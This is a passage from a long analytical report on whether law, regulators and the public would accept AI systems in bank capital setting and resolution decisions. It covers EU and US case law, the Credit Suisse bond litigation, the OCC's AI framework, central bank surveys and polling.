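Someone needs to be able to stop automatic lending, for example when an insolvent bank is draining the facility. But if officials can cancel a loan at any moment, banks again can't be sure that help will arrive, which is the uncertainty automation was meant to remove. One compromise would be to guarantee the first night's lending up to a fixed amount and let officials decide on everything after that. Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on the first day of its run, which gives some idea of how large that amount might have to be.

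## Whether the law allows a machine to decide

An authority would need legal power to automate anything beyond a night's emergency lending. Statutes name the bodies that set bank capital and deal with failing banks, and those who lose money from these bodies' decisions can demand reasons, court review and sometimes a hearing. Legislators wrote these rules for human officials and rarely mentioned software, so lawyers mostly have to apply old principles to automated decisions.

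### Who may hold the power

The main obstacle in EU law is a 1958 judgment in a case brought by Meroni, an Italian steel company. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let outside bodies run a scheme to even out scrap metal prices, and Meroni challenged what they charged it. The judges held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can check their use strictly against objective criteria, but may not delegate wide discretion. This is because reconciling conflicting aims means making policy, which the treaties reserve for the institutions. The Court of Justice of the European Union calls delegating such discretion an "actual transfer of responsibility".

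The High Authority had kept the right to refuse its approval, but the judges held that this was not enough. Their reasoning is directly relevant to a system whose decisions take effect unless a person objects. An official who can only veto an AI's rescue scheme has about as much power as the High Authority did.

The Single Resolution Board is an agency, so under the Meroni limit it can't put a resolution scheme into force without the Commission's endorsement. Investors in the Spanish bank Banco Popular challenged this arrangement in court after the Board placed the bank in resolution on 7 June 2017, wiped out its shareholders and sold it to Banco Santander for one euro. In June 2022 the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, dismissed five actions by investors but held that they could challenge the Board's scheme directly, according to a summary by the Court of Justice of the European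 Union.

The Court of Justice overturned that last point on 18 June 2024. The Board's scheme had no binding force until the Commission endorsed it, so investors had to sue over the endorsement. The judges thought the arrangement respected Meroni because the Commission has more than a veto. Its representative attends the Board's meetings, takes part in the debates and sees all the documents, and the Commission must take full responsibility for any scheme it endorses.

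Investors who sue over an endorsement can still challenge the contents of the scheme. The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2025), on the Slovenian subsidiary of Russia's Sberbank, treats the Commission as agreeing with the facts and reasons in any scheme it endorses. If the Commission endorsed a scheme drafted by AI, it would presumably have to defend the AI's reasoning as its own and could not answer a shareholder by citing the model's recommendation to sell.

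The Court has been less strict about decisions not to use resolution. In February 2018 the Latvian bank ABLV could no longer make payments in dollars after the US Treasury proposed to label it a money-laundering concern. The ECB found it failing or likely to fail, and the Single Resolution Board decided that resolution was not in the public interest. ABLV argued that the Board had no power to decide this. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest December 2025* (2026) reports that the judges disagreed and saw no conflict with Meroni. The Board welcomed the confirmation that it needs no endorsement from other institutions for these decisions. An agency can therefore refuse resolution by itself, which can leave a bank facing ordinary wind-down.

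No EU court seems to have ruled on whether the Meroni limit applies to software. A program isn't a separate body, and officials already use many programs. A fixed formula for a capital requirement also looks like permitted delegation, because the institution writes the criteria and anyone can check the result. A learning system fits less well because nobody wrote its criteria. Delegating the choice between a sale, a bail-in and liquidation would be the hardest to justify. In 2024 the Court described that choice as balancing financial stability, the single market, national budgets and the interests of shareholders and creditors, which is the kind of judgement it reserves for the institutions.

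EU law does allow a body to adopt a decision by not objecting to it. In January 2019 the ECB's Supervisory Board approved a draft decision to inspect PNB Banka, another Latvian bank, and sent it to the Governing Council. According to the Court of Justice's judgment of 1 August 2025, the Council raised no objection, and eleven days after the Board approved the draft, the decision took effect as if the Council had voted for it. An authority could let an AI's drafts take effect the same way. But the PNB draft concerned only an inspection, and people had approved it before it went to the Council.

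### Reasons and a hearing

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges EU authorities to give reasons for their decisions. It also gives people the right to see their file and the right to be heard before an authority takes an individual measure that would harm them. Companies can rely on these rights too.

A dispute over a bank levy gives some idea of how much explanation a calculated figure needs. The Single Resolution Board charges banks for the industry's resolution fund, and the German bank Landesbank Baden-Württemberg contested its bill. The General Court found that the Board's decision contained almost no information about the calculation and that its annex did not let the bank verify the amount. IEU Monitoring reports that, on appeal, the Court of Justice replaced that judgment with its own but still annulled the Board's decision as it applied to the bank.

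The levy came from a published formula, not a learning system. The problem was that each bank's bill depended partly on other banks' confidential figures. An AI system that set capital requirements by comparing banks with their rivals would have the same problem, even if officials could explain its results.

The right to a hearing is more flexible, as the Sberbank case illustrates. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and customers started withdrawing deposits from Sberbank's European subsidiaries. On 27 February the ECB found the Slovenian subsidiary likely to fail. The next day Slovenia's central bank looked for buyers, and on 1 March the Board and the Commission approved its sale to Nova Ljubljanska Banka for about €5.1 million. The Austrian parent company, which owned 99.9 percent of the shares, had no hearing before they approved the sale.

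The General Court accepted that the parent had a right to be heard, even though the authorities had not addressed the decision to it. But authorities may limit that right to protect financial stability, and the judges noted that a resolution must happen very quickly to prevent contagion.

AI could make a short hearing more practical. If a system drafts a scheme in an hour, the owners could have part of the weekend to respond, and the system could process their reply at once. The hearing is meant to let the authority correct errors and consider facts the owners supply, so their reply must be able to change the result. Suppose the owners have found an investor who promises to put in €500 million on Monday. If the system cannot judge whether the promise is genuine, an official must do so and be free to stop the sale.

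### What a court checks

EU courts rarely redo an authority's technical analysis. On complex questions, they check whether the authority followed the procedure, got the facts right, and avoided obvious errors and misuse of its powers, but they decide points of law for themselves. The Court of Justice digest sets out this test in a case about cyanamide, a chemical used in pesticides. Judges took a similar approach in the Banco Popular case. In 2023 they found that the valuer, the accounting firm Deloitte, had used a correct method and made no obvious errors, according to Euronews (2023). They also rejected claims of bias in Deloitte's report, which had concluded that investors would have done no better in ordinary insolvency.

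This restraint should help an authority that uses AI. If a court can accept an outside firm's estimate of a liquidation that never happened, it can also accept a model's. But the evidence must be reliable, complete and capable of supporting the conclusion, and an early-warning model's alarm alone could hardly justify closing a bank.

The authority must also be able to show that it exercised its discretion and considered all the relevant factors. This is the hardest part of the test to meet for an official who signs whatever the system proposes. If the records showed that a board had approved all 200 recommendations it received, each within a minute, a bank's lawyers would have a good argument that the board had not exercised its discretion.

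A legal question may also remain unsettled long after the decision. In September 2025, eight years after the sale of Banco Popular, the Court of Justice of the European Union announced in *Banco Popular* (2025) that certain claims brought against the bank before its resolution were enforceable against Santander. Anyone who priced the bank in 2017, with or without AI, had to guess how judges would decide that question.

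### What the AI Act and data-protection law add

The EU's AI Act (2024) imposes strict duties, including human oversight, on the systems in its high-risk list. The list includes AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness or prices their life or health insurance, but not AI used in a supervisor's decisions about a bank's capital or resolution. The preamble adds that systems which EU law provides for calculating banks' capital requirements should not count as high-risk.

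Data-protection law leaves a similar gap. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that seriously affect a person. A separate regulation applies a parallel rule to EU institutions such as the ECB. Both rules protect living people, not companies, so a bank can't use them to contest its capital requirement. Its chief executive might be able to use them if a system decided without human involvement that she was unfit for the job. Bondholders who lost money in a bail-in would have a weaker case, because the system would have analysed the bank's data rather than theirs.

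In 2023 the Court of Justice held that an automated score from Schufa, a German credit agency, is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even when a person formally makes the final decision. The judges considered the score's influence as well as who signed the refusal. Banks can't invoke that ruling directly, but their lawyers could urge judges to examine a supervisor's reliance on AI in the same way.

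### The American argument for machine decisions

American lawyers have argued more openly for letting machines decide. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr contend that federal agencies can lawfully rely on machine learning, even to make some decisions without an official deciding each one.

Under the US Constitution, Congress can delegate power only if it gives an "intelligible principle" to guide how that power is used. Coglianese and Lehr think learning algorithms can meet this condition because an algorithm cannot run until someone has stated its goal in mathematical terms. Courts are also wary of delegation to private parties, who may use public power for their own benefit, but an algorithm has no business interests. Coglianese and Lehr compare it to a measuring instrument that officials choose and remain responsible for.

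Due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, requires courts to weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the government's interest. Coglianese and Lehr argue that this test may favour an algorithm if it makes fewer mistakes than officials. An agency could give reasons by disclosing the algorithm's goal, data and accuracy tests, without tracing how the algorithm reached each result. American courts often defer to agencies on such technical questions.

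The argument about goals applies much better to the FDIC's least-cost rule than to a systemic rescue, where nobody has set the objective in advance. It doesn't apply to language models that work without a stated objective, which few people had in mind in 2017.

Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron raise a broader objection in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021). Legislators and courts trust agencies with wide powers because of their expertise and judgement. An agency that relies on tools its staff don't understand weakens the case for giving it those powers. An agency could reply that choosing and testing a better tool also takes expertise. That reply is more convincing for bank-failure models than for advice on systemic crises, which is hard to test.

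Good average accuracy may also not be enough for the person or company that a decision goes against. In a 2017 case, Houston teachers challenged their school district for using scores from a private company's secret algorithm to make decisions about their jobs. A federal judge allowed their due-process claim to proceed because they had no meaningful way to check the scores. The banks that sued over the Federal Reserve's stress-test models similarly complained that they could not reproduce the figures.

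The White House budget office issued rules in April 2025 for federal agencies' own use of AI. A system is high-impact under these rules if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as rights, access to credit or critical infrastructure. A system for deciding whether to close large banks would probably qualify. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, train their operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. Officials can waive some of these duties. Because the rules are management instructions, a bank might not be able to enforce them in court.

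The systemic-risk exception requires a two-thirds vote of each of two boards. That requirement does not prevent board members from following an AI's recommendation, just as they often follow their staff's. The AI itself could not vote, because the statute counts the votes of board members.

Older case law limits how passive those members may be. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that the official who decides must consider the evidence, although subordinates may sift and analyse it first. In 1941, in the same dispute, the Court held that judges should not question an official about how he reached his decision. A board member who follows the machine's recommendation without reading any of the evidence therefore breaks the 1936 rule, but a bank would struggle to prove it.

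American law can also let officials take over a financial company before its objections are decided. In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), the Supreme Court let officials take over a savings association before holding a hearing. If a large financial company resists receivership under the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, a judge has 24 hours to review the Treasury Secretary's decision, and the receivership goes ahead if the judge hasn't ruled by then. An AI system could help officials prepare the case faster, but the judge would get no extra time to examine the model behind it.

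**The United Kingdom.** British courts have long allowed civil servants to use a minister's powers because the minister answers to Parliament for what they do. It is unclear whether software could act for an authority on the same basis. The Social Security Act 1998 settles the matter for benefits by allowing a computer to make decisions if an official is responsible for operating it. The Banking Act 2009 has no comparable clause for the Bank of England or the Treasury.

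### The Credit Suisse bonds

The Credit Suisse case in Switzerland is a current example of judges reviewing a rescue afterwards. In 2023 FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, ordered the bank's CoCo bonds, with a face value of about 16 billion francs, to be written off. The bondholders lost everything, while shareholders received something in the takeover. In October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court held that the order lacked a sufficient legal basis, according to Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*. FINMA and UBS appealed, and the Federal Supreme Court suspended the ruling's effect, so the bonds remain worthless for now. The appeal was still open in October 2026, according to Bloomberg's *UBS Defeats Ex-Credit Suisse Managing Directors’ Back-Pay Claims*.

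Even if the bondholders ultimately win, they may not get their money quickly. Khosa (2026) notes in *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* that the 2025 ruling neither reinstated the bonds nor awarded compensation. Khosa's law firm is organising claims for bondholders, so it has an interest in the outcome. Japanese investors have started a separate case against Switzerland under a trade treaty. A US lawsuit failed in July 2026, when an appeals court held that Switzerland was immune because it had acted as a regulator, according to Bluewin's *U.S. Court of Appeals Dismisses AT1 Lawsuit Against Switzerland*.

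Much of the legal argument is about what words mean. Credit Suisse had also paid staff with certificates modelled on the bonds, and these lost their value if a "viability event" occurred. Former managers argued that no such event had occurred, since the bank still met its minimum capital requirements and the state's help dealt with a shortage of cash. One arbitrator rejected this, finding that "capital adequacy" broadly includes a bank's ability to keep functioning under stress. Another reached the opposite conclusion and awarded a former trading executive almost $1 million.

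An AI system could have read the same clauses and produced a confident answer in seconds, but a trained arbitrator would have disagreed whichever answer it gave. At best, it could have warned FINMA that the legal basis was disputed and estimated the chance of losing in court. Officials would still have had to decide whether to accept that risk on a Sunday evening, shortly before the markets opened.

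The Supreme Court has already reversed the lower court on another part of the rescue. The finance ministry had cut the bonuses of Credit Suisse's top managers, and in 2025 the lower court ruled for the managers. *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court upheld the cuts in a judgment published in October 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*, the judges found the lower court's reading of the law too narrow and stressed the public interest in keeping state aid out of bankers' pay. The judgment might encourage FINMA, but the bonds involve a different order and different wording.

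The bond case has lasted more than three years. If an AI system had recommended the write-off, judges in 2026 might want to know what data it had in March 2023 and whether it would produce the same answer again. An authority that relied on AI would therefore have to keep the exact version it used, and every input and instruction, until the last appeal ended.

### What an official can adopt, and what needs a new law

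Under current law in the EU, the United States and the UK, a machine cannot make a rescue or resolution decision alone. The statutes give that power to particular bodies and officials, and a scheme that none of them had adopted would have no legal force. The same applies to the extra capital that a supervisor requires of an individual bank. The AI Act doesn't mention these decisions, but the absence of a special restriction doesn't give an authority a new power.

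Officials may use AI to estimate losses, rank the bids for a failing bank, draft the scheme and recommend a choice, provided that those who sign can explain the result, respond to objections and show that they could have decided otherwise. It is less clear whether the law allows a system whose decisions take effect unless someone objects. The ECB's procedure suggests that silence can sometimes count as approval, but Meroni suggests that a right to refuse is not enough on its own when the decision involves wide discretion.

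New legislation could go further, most easily in the UK, where Parliament could extend the computer clause from benefits to banking. The US Congress would need to supply a guiding principle and comply with the constitutional rule that only properly appointed officers may exercise significant federal power. EU lawmakers could authorise automated calculations with fixed criteria, but if the Meroni limit applies, they could not let a machine choose between a rescue and a wind-down through an ordinary regulation, because that limit comes from the treaties.

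German administrative law allows a fully automated decision only where legislation permits it and the authority has no discretion. Applied to banks, that rule could allow a machine to set a capital minimum using a fixed formula, but not to judge a bank's management on the supervisor's behalf.

Lawmakers could make such a rule cover more decisions by replacing open tests, such as the public interest, with exact thresholds. Hertig notes that AI performs worse when the future differs from the past, which is also when open standards work better than fixed rules. He hopes legislators can amend the law and programmers can adjust the code where AI-driven decisions conflict with what voters want. That could work for capital requirements, but an amendment passed after a bank's sale would come too late for its owners and creditors.

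## What regulators and banks accept

The law lets officials use AI for most of the work leading up to a decision, so its present role depends largely on how far authorities choose to go. Their own use of AI shows what they will trust it with, as do the conditions they set for banks. Banks are adopting AI faster than the authorities and have begun to use systems that act without waiting for approval.

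### What authorities use AI for

Central banks use AI mostly to prepare information, well before anyone makes a decision. BIS's *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), a report to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, describes how they look for errors in large datasets with a method called an isolation forest. The method repeatedly splits the records at random until each one is alone. A loan entered as €5 billion among loans of about €5 million is alone after a split or two, while an ordinary loan takes many splits, so a record that separates quickly is probably wrong. In one arrangement, experts check the records the model flags, and their answers improve the model.

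The table places this and other uses on the first section's five-step scale, which runs from AI that supplies data to AI that decides alone. It includes the American securities regulator and Japan because Hertig described their uses in 2021. The New York example is closer to traditional statistics than to AI.

| Authority | What the system does | Step |
|---|---|---|
| European Central Bank | Looks for errors in the data behind the euro short-term rate, an overnight interest rate | 1 |
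| Bank of England | Predicts bank distress, in staff research | 1 |
| Federal Reserve Bank of New York | Estimates current economic growth from many data series | 1 |
| Market surveillance in Japan | Flags possible market manipulation and fraudulent transfers | 1 |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission | Picks out investment advisers' filings that may merit investigation | 2 |
| US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | Helps write guidance for bank examiners | 2 |

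The securities regulator's algorithms were five times better than random selection at finding filings to investigate. If 2 in every 100 filings merit a closer look, about 10 in every 100 that the algorithms select will merit one, and investigators will find nothing in the other 90. That is a good result for a tool used to choose which filings people examine first.

Other systems work on text. BIS staff retrained general language models on thousands of central bankers' speeches and research papers. This raised the models' accuracy on central banking vocabulary from 50 or 60 percent to about 90 percent, which still leaves about one error in ten. Some central banks have built assistants that help supervisors find relevant guidance, and according to Fintech News Switzerland, a growing number are developing platforms to manage supervisory documents.

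None of these systems sets a bank's capital requirement or closes a bank. The Federal Reserve's stress test comes closest, because its models produce a binding capital buffer for each large bank. But those models are conventional, and officials write both the models and the scenario. The FDIC's least-cost comparison of bids for a failed bank would be an obvious candidate for step two.

### What central banks say in surveys

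*Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* (Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that covered 60 jurisdictions between September and November 2024. About 88 percent of the central banks that responded already used generative AI, mainly to write text and computer code. Almost half called AI a high strategic priority. Most were spending less than 5 percent of their budgets on it, but nearly half planned to spend at least that much within three years.

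The survey also compared how much central banks expected from AI in each area with how many projects they had there. They had many projects in statistics and economic research but few in the supervision of individual banks, despite expecting a lot from AI in that area.

Reluctance to give up decisions is only one possible explanation for that gap. Araujo and colleagues also found worries about privacy, cyber security and a shortage of skilled staff. Central banks hesitate to put sensitive data on outside companies' computers, and supervisors hold some of the most sensitive data they have. An authority without a secure system for reading inspection reports would have few projects even if its officials were eager to delegate.

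The Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum (OMFIF) is a think tank for central banks and public investors. In its 2025 survey, 61 percent of central banks said AI was not yet supporting their operations in any meaningful way, according to OMFIF's *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* (2025). This is compatible with the previous result, because a central bank whose economists use a chatbot to tidy up their prose can truthfully say both that it uses generative AI and that AI does nothing important there. The OMFIF survey also concerns the management of foreign reserves, the currencies and gold a central bank holds, rather than the supervision of banks.

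OMFIF separately reports the views of ten central banks from Europe, Africa, Asia and Latin America that held talks with a working group of three financial firms. These central banks together manage about $6.5 trillion, according to NDTV's *World's Central Banks Are Wary Of AI, Struggling To Quit The Dollar*. They let AI scan news, summarise reports and flag anomalies, but kept it away from decisions with financial, reputational or political consequences. One participant said that "decisions must remain with people". The central banks that used AI most were also the most worried about it. One central bank that was testing AI to monitor markets feared that crises which once took days would take minutes.

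Ten central banks are too few to represent the rest, and choosing investments isn't the same as supervising banks. Still, reserve management should be one of the easier tasks to delegate to AI. A portfolio is priced every day, so poor results soon expose a bad system, and a central bank can usually sell what the system bought. If central banks won't let AI choose bonds, they are unlikely to let it choose which bank to close, a decision that nobody can reverse and whose result may be disputed for years.

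The surveys also go out of date quickly. Central banks answered the larger one in late 2024, when they mostly knew generative AI as a tool for drafting and searching. By late 2026, American regulators were telling their examiners how to assess AI agents that make payments.

### What supervisors ask of banks' AI

On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, issued the most detailed statement of what a supervisor wants from AI. It is a framework for the OCC's examiners on banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the US government's name for AI since an executive order in October. The framework covers ordinary business such as lending, payments and fraud detection, and focuses on generative AI and on agents that can act by themselves.

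The framework's main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, and that technical sophistication matters less. For example, the OCC says a simple program with permission to start transactions can be more dangerous than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

OCC examiners can sort banks' uses of AI into four tiers. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists seven factors behind the tiers: the consequences of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers or money, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, whether anyone can explain the output, and where the system came from. The first three columns below condense the tiers from another law firm's account, Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework*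 (2026). The last column applies the same tests to a financial authority's own work, which the framework doesn't cover.

| Tier | Typical features | Examples in a bank | Comparable task at an authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Critical | Acts directly, with high impact, and is hard to reverse | Autonomous payments, instant credit decisions | Putting a bank into resolution |
| 2. High | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision, while a person monitors it | AI-assisted underwriting, handling money-laundering alerts | Proposing a bank's extra capital |
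| 3. Moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve, with limited sensitive data | Summarising documents for a loan file | Summarising a bank's published accounts |
| 4. Low | Takes no direct action and sees no customer or financial data | Answering general staff questions | Answering questions about the rulebook |

Setting extra capital is the hardest of the authority's tasks to assign to a tier. If a supervisor must approve the figure and can change it next quarter, the task has some features of tier three. But the system would need confidential data, and a supervisor with no other estimate might rely heavily on its figure. If the figure took effect without approval, the task would move towards tier one.

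Uses in tier one are not forbidden. The OCC, an American regulator, accepts that banks may let AI agents make payments without a person approving each one, provided the banks' controls match the risk. This weakens any claim that supervisors reject consequential decisions by machines on principle.

The comparison with payments is limited because payments are far more frequent than bank closures. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 payments a day and gets one in a thousand wrong. The bank sees about ten errors a day, refunds the customers and corrects the agent within a week. If an authority closed five banks a year using a system with the same error rate, it would make its first mistake after about 200 years on average. It couldn't correct a wrongful closure with a refund, and it would have to close many banks before it could tell this system from one that was wrong one time in ten.

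### More than a click

Under the OCC's framework, a human can be in the loop or on the loop, and a person on the loop should have the practical ability to stop the system. The right form of oversight depends on how serious the consequences are and whether the bank can undo them.

Crowell & Moring quote the framework's warning against reducing human roles to "a nominal click". The National Law Review says that approval amounting to little more than clicking a button will not necessarily provide meaningful oversight. Reviewers need the expertise and information to judge what the system proposes, and the authority and capacity to change or reject it. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that large volumes of approvals, or too little time to step in, may undermine oversight.

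Money-laundering alerts show how easily that can happen. According to the BIS, it is not uncommon for 95 percent or more of the alerts from banks' existing rule-based systems to be false. An employee who has to clear 400 alerts in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and about 380 of them are false. A bank therefore has good reason to let AI recommend which to dismiss. The employee then approves hundreds of correct dismissals in a row before reaching a wrong one, and has little more than a minute to notice it.

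In a bank failure, by contrast, an official sees few recommendations and gives each one a great deal of attention, so the OCC's concern about volume hardly applies. Its concern about time still does, because a resolution board that receives an AI's scheme at ten on Sunday evening and must act before the markets open may be too rushed to test the scheme's assumptions, however senior its members are. Capital requirements are much more like the alerts, since an authority with 5,000 banks and monthly updates would have to approve 60,000 figures a year.

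Some of the framework's other ideas would also work well for an authority's own systems. If an AI system acts outside its approved purpose, examiners may treat that as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. A system approved to estimate a bank's losses should therefore not start proposing buyers for the bank. Under the framework, banks should also consider limits on how fast a system can act and ways to shut it down, because it can do harm while running normally. A bank that uses a supplier's model generally remains responsible for managing the risks.

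The OCC disclosed in a footnote that AI helped prepare the framework and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. By the framework's own reasoning, the value of that approval depends on how much time and freedom the reviewer had, which the footnote doesn't describe. The stakes are much higher in a bank closure, so an authority that used AI to recommend one would need to tell the bank's owners much more than that a human had approved it.

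### How firm the standards are

The OCC's framework creates no new duties for banks and isn't meant for self-assessment, although banks' lawyers are already advising them to study it. Crowell & Moring point out that under rules in force since 2 November 2026, the OCC and the FDIC can issue a formal criticism, known as a matter requiring attention, only for an actual violation of the law or an imprudent practice that meets set tests of financial risk. An examiner who finds a reviewer clicking "approve" all day can raise the concern, but that behavior alone would not justify a formal criticism.

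State regulators have taken a similar approach. On 16 September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released its own framework, which the National Law Review describes as a discretionary tool. Each state decides how much of it to adopt. The framework gives examiners opening questions, a list of documents to request and an optional worksheet for ranking the risk of each AI use. It focuses particularly on AI that firms buy from suppliers.

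Both documents fill a gap left by the federal banking agencies, which excluded generative AI and agents when they revised their guidance on models in April 2026. The agencies said in OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) that they planned to ask for information about banks' use of such systems. According to Crowell & Moring, Reuters reported in October that all three agencies were asking banks about their AI controls.

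American supervisors therefore broadly agree on what good oversight requires, but their guidance is not binding, and they wrote it for banks' everyday business. An authority that wanted AI to help set capital could borrow the tests, but it could not cite either framework as proof that its system met an established standard.

### Who would gain from AI supervision

Hertig expects officials' own interests to favour using AI, on the whole. An authority that ignored AI would risk being blamed after the next scandal for using obsolete technology, and it would fall behind the banks it supervises. Taxpayers may also like cheaper supervision.

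Hertig thinks AI would also make supervisors more independent of lawmakers, because code is harder to assess than a person's decision. This benefit to officials is less attractive to everyone else. When a supervisor misjudges a bank, a parliamentary committee can ask what she knew and why she waited. If she followed a system with hundreds of variables, the committee may find it harder to show that she mismanaged anything, unless it finds a fault in the program or its data.

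Hertig expects large banks to favour automated supervision too, or at least not object, because they already use AI in their own operations. In a 2019 survey by British regulators, which Hertig cites, 57 percent of respondents used it for risk management and compliance. Banks with better technology might also learn to game an automated supervisor while smaller rivals could not. Hertig infers all this from banks' incentives, but their behaviour gives reason to doubt part of it, since banking groups sued when the Federal Reserve's undisclosed models raised the capital that banks had to hold.

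Both can be true if banks care most about how a system affects them. A program that checks their reports quickly saves them money. A program that raises their capital requirement for reasons they can't follow costs them money, and they have no reason to prefer it to an official. They may also want people in charge when things go badly, because they expect to need lenient treatment one day and people can be persuaded to give it. During the pandemic, many national policymakers favoured letting banks put off recognising loan losses. Hertig thinks the circumstances justified intervention, but he also describes the pandemic as an example of how lobbyists obtain lenient treatment.

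Officials' caution deserves the same suspicion. Representatives of the US Securities and Exchange Commission have called it premature to think of AI as the next market regulator, and Hertig calls this "possibly self-interested". The ten central banks that spoke to OMFIF also have powers and jobs to protect, so they would likely be reluctant to admit it if AI were better at their work.

Two facts suggest that officials believe what they say about the risks. First, the heaviest users of AI in OMFIF's group were the most worried, and they have seen its mistakes at first hand. Second, the OCC asks for meaningful human review inside banks, where its own officials' jobs are not at stake. It made this request only a month after the executive order, while declaring its support for reasonable adoption of AI, so it had some political reason to play down the dangers. Neither fact shows that people would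 make better decisions about capital or rescues than AI would.

For now, self-interest and prudence also both favor having AI recommend and an official sign. This arrangement keeps the official's power intact, offers some protection from blame if the decision goes wrong, and satisfies current law. It may also be the right arrangement. A better test of motives would be a task where AI has a proven advantage and mistakes do little harm, such as choosing which banks to inspect first. If an authority's own trials showed that a model found more weak banks, the authority would struggle to defend its insistence on choosing by hand as prudent.

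### Two ways to try it

Hertig sets out two ways to introduce AI supervision. An authority could start with activities where supervision is already digital or easy to digitize, such as trading or retail banking, and later move to more complicated ones such as investment banking. Or it could choose a few representative banks and let AI supervise everything they do, while the existing supervisors continue in parallel.

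Starting with activities treats all banks alike, but Hertig thinks it may be much harder to carry out, partly because a bank's equity covers losses anywhere in the business. Someone would still have to combine the AI's assessment of the mortgages with a supervisor's assessment of the trading desk. If the AI were more lenient, the bank could also try to move risks into the part the AI supervised. German banks faced a similar split when only some of their portfolios had approved models, and they reported lower risks where doing so reduced the capital they needed.

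A pilot avoids that problem, but its results depend on which banks take part. Hertig describes it as voluntary and warns of adverse selection, in which the volunteers differ from the other banks in a way that distorts the result. Suppose that, compared with current supervision, the system would lower the capital requirement by one percentage point at five banks and raise it by one point at five others. If the banks can guess which group they are in, only the first five volunteer. The pilot then seems to show that AI cuts requirements by one point, even though the average across all ten banks would not change.

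An authority could avoid this problem by keeping the supervisors' figure binding and calculating the AI's figure alongside it. The banks would then have nothing to gain or lose by taking part, so the authority could choose them at random. Supervisors would have to record their own figure before seeing the AI's. Otherwise the AI's figure would influence theirs, and the two would soon converge. After a few years, the authority could check which figure had better matched the losses that followed.

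A pilot would provide very little evidence about failing banks. About 0.34 percent of banks fail each year in the long American record that Correia and colleagues compiled. At that rate, a pilot with 20 banks would include one failure roughly every 15 years, and the system being tested would be obsolete long before the first failure.

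## What the public accepts

The public might object to using AI even if a trial showed that it predicts bank losses better than supervisors do. When Quinnipiac University (2026) polled Americans in March, most wanted a person involved in reading medical scans even if the AI tool had proved more accurate.

Pollsters seem not to have asked people whether AI should set bank capital or choose which banks to rescue. The closest evidence is an experiment on interest rates. Most of the other evidence is about budgets, wind turbines and sharing small sums among strangers, so it bears on bank rescues only indirectly.

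### Distrust of the people in charge

There is some evidence that people who distrust bankers and politicians prefer an impartial machine. *Ad Machina* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) reports a summer 2024 survey of about 2,500 Americans on whether they would support AI setting the Federal Reserve's interest rate. President Trump had first appointed Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, and President Biden had reappointed him, so mentioning only one appointment could make him look like an ally or an opponent. Support for AI was higher among respondents told that a president from the other party had appointed him.

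The size of the effect differs between versions of the study. In conference versions, DiGiuseppe, Rommel and Kern reported 35 percent of a standard deviation, and DiGiuseppe reported 60 percent, with a range of 27 to 94, for people who had changed their minds about Powell's allegiance. In the 2025 paper, the figure for that group is over 45 percent. If that is also a share of a standard deviation, it would move someone from the middle of opinion to above about two thirds of respondents, which is a large shift for one fact about who appointed whom. But the experiment measured a change in support, which can be large even if most people remain opposed.

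Kuang, Weber and Xie (2024) surveyed 5,205 US consumers for *Perceived Political Bias of the Federal Reserve*. Most Republican-leaning respondents and most Democratic-leaning respondents thought the Fed favoured the other party. An AI system that both sides considered neutral could therefore appeal to both.

Seeming neutral would be harder in a bank rescue. If a Treasury Secretary from the other party chose the figure for taxpayers' losses in an algorithm like that of Petrone and colleagues, voters could shift their suspicion from the decision-maker to whoever set up the algorithm. An independent official might also meet some of the demand for neutrality. YouGov (2026) found in January that Americans trusted Powell more than Trump to set interest rates.

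Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* describes a poll of only those likely US voters aged 18 to 39. In it, 41 percent favoured taking power away from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI control most public policy decisions. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored the poll. The question, as The Washington Times (2025) printed it, begins "If AI continues to improve", which prompts respondents to imagine a better system without specifying what it would be better at.

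Answers to broad survey questions about AI in government vary widely. In a 2019 survey, 25 percent of Europeans favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country, with 43 percent in favour in the Netherlands and 19 percent in Portugal. In a 2023 German survey, about 15 percent supported AI in political decisions.

Americans also express more doubt than enthusiasm about AI in everyday finance. Consumer Reports' *AI in Financial Services 2025 Report* (2026) found that 42 percent felt negative about its growing use in financial services and 18 percent felt positive. Depending on the task, between 56 and 74 percent were at least somewhat uncomfortable with letting AI agents act for them. Experience with AI has not removed this reluctance. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72 percent of US adults have used a major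 AI tool, up from 50 percent in November 2024, but that they are far less comfortable when AI makes decisions about them.

### One budget, three ways to decide it

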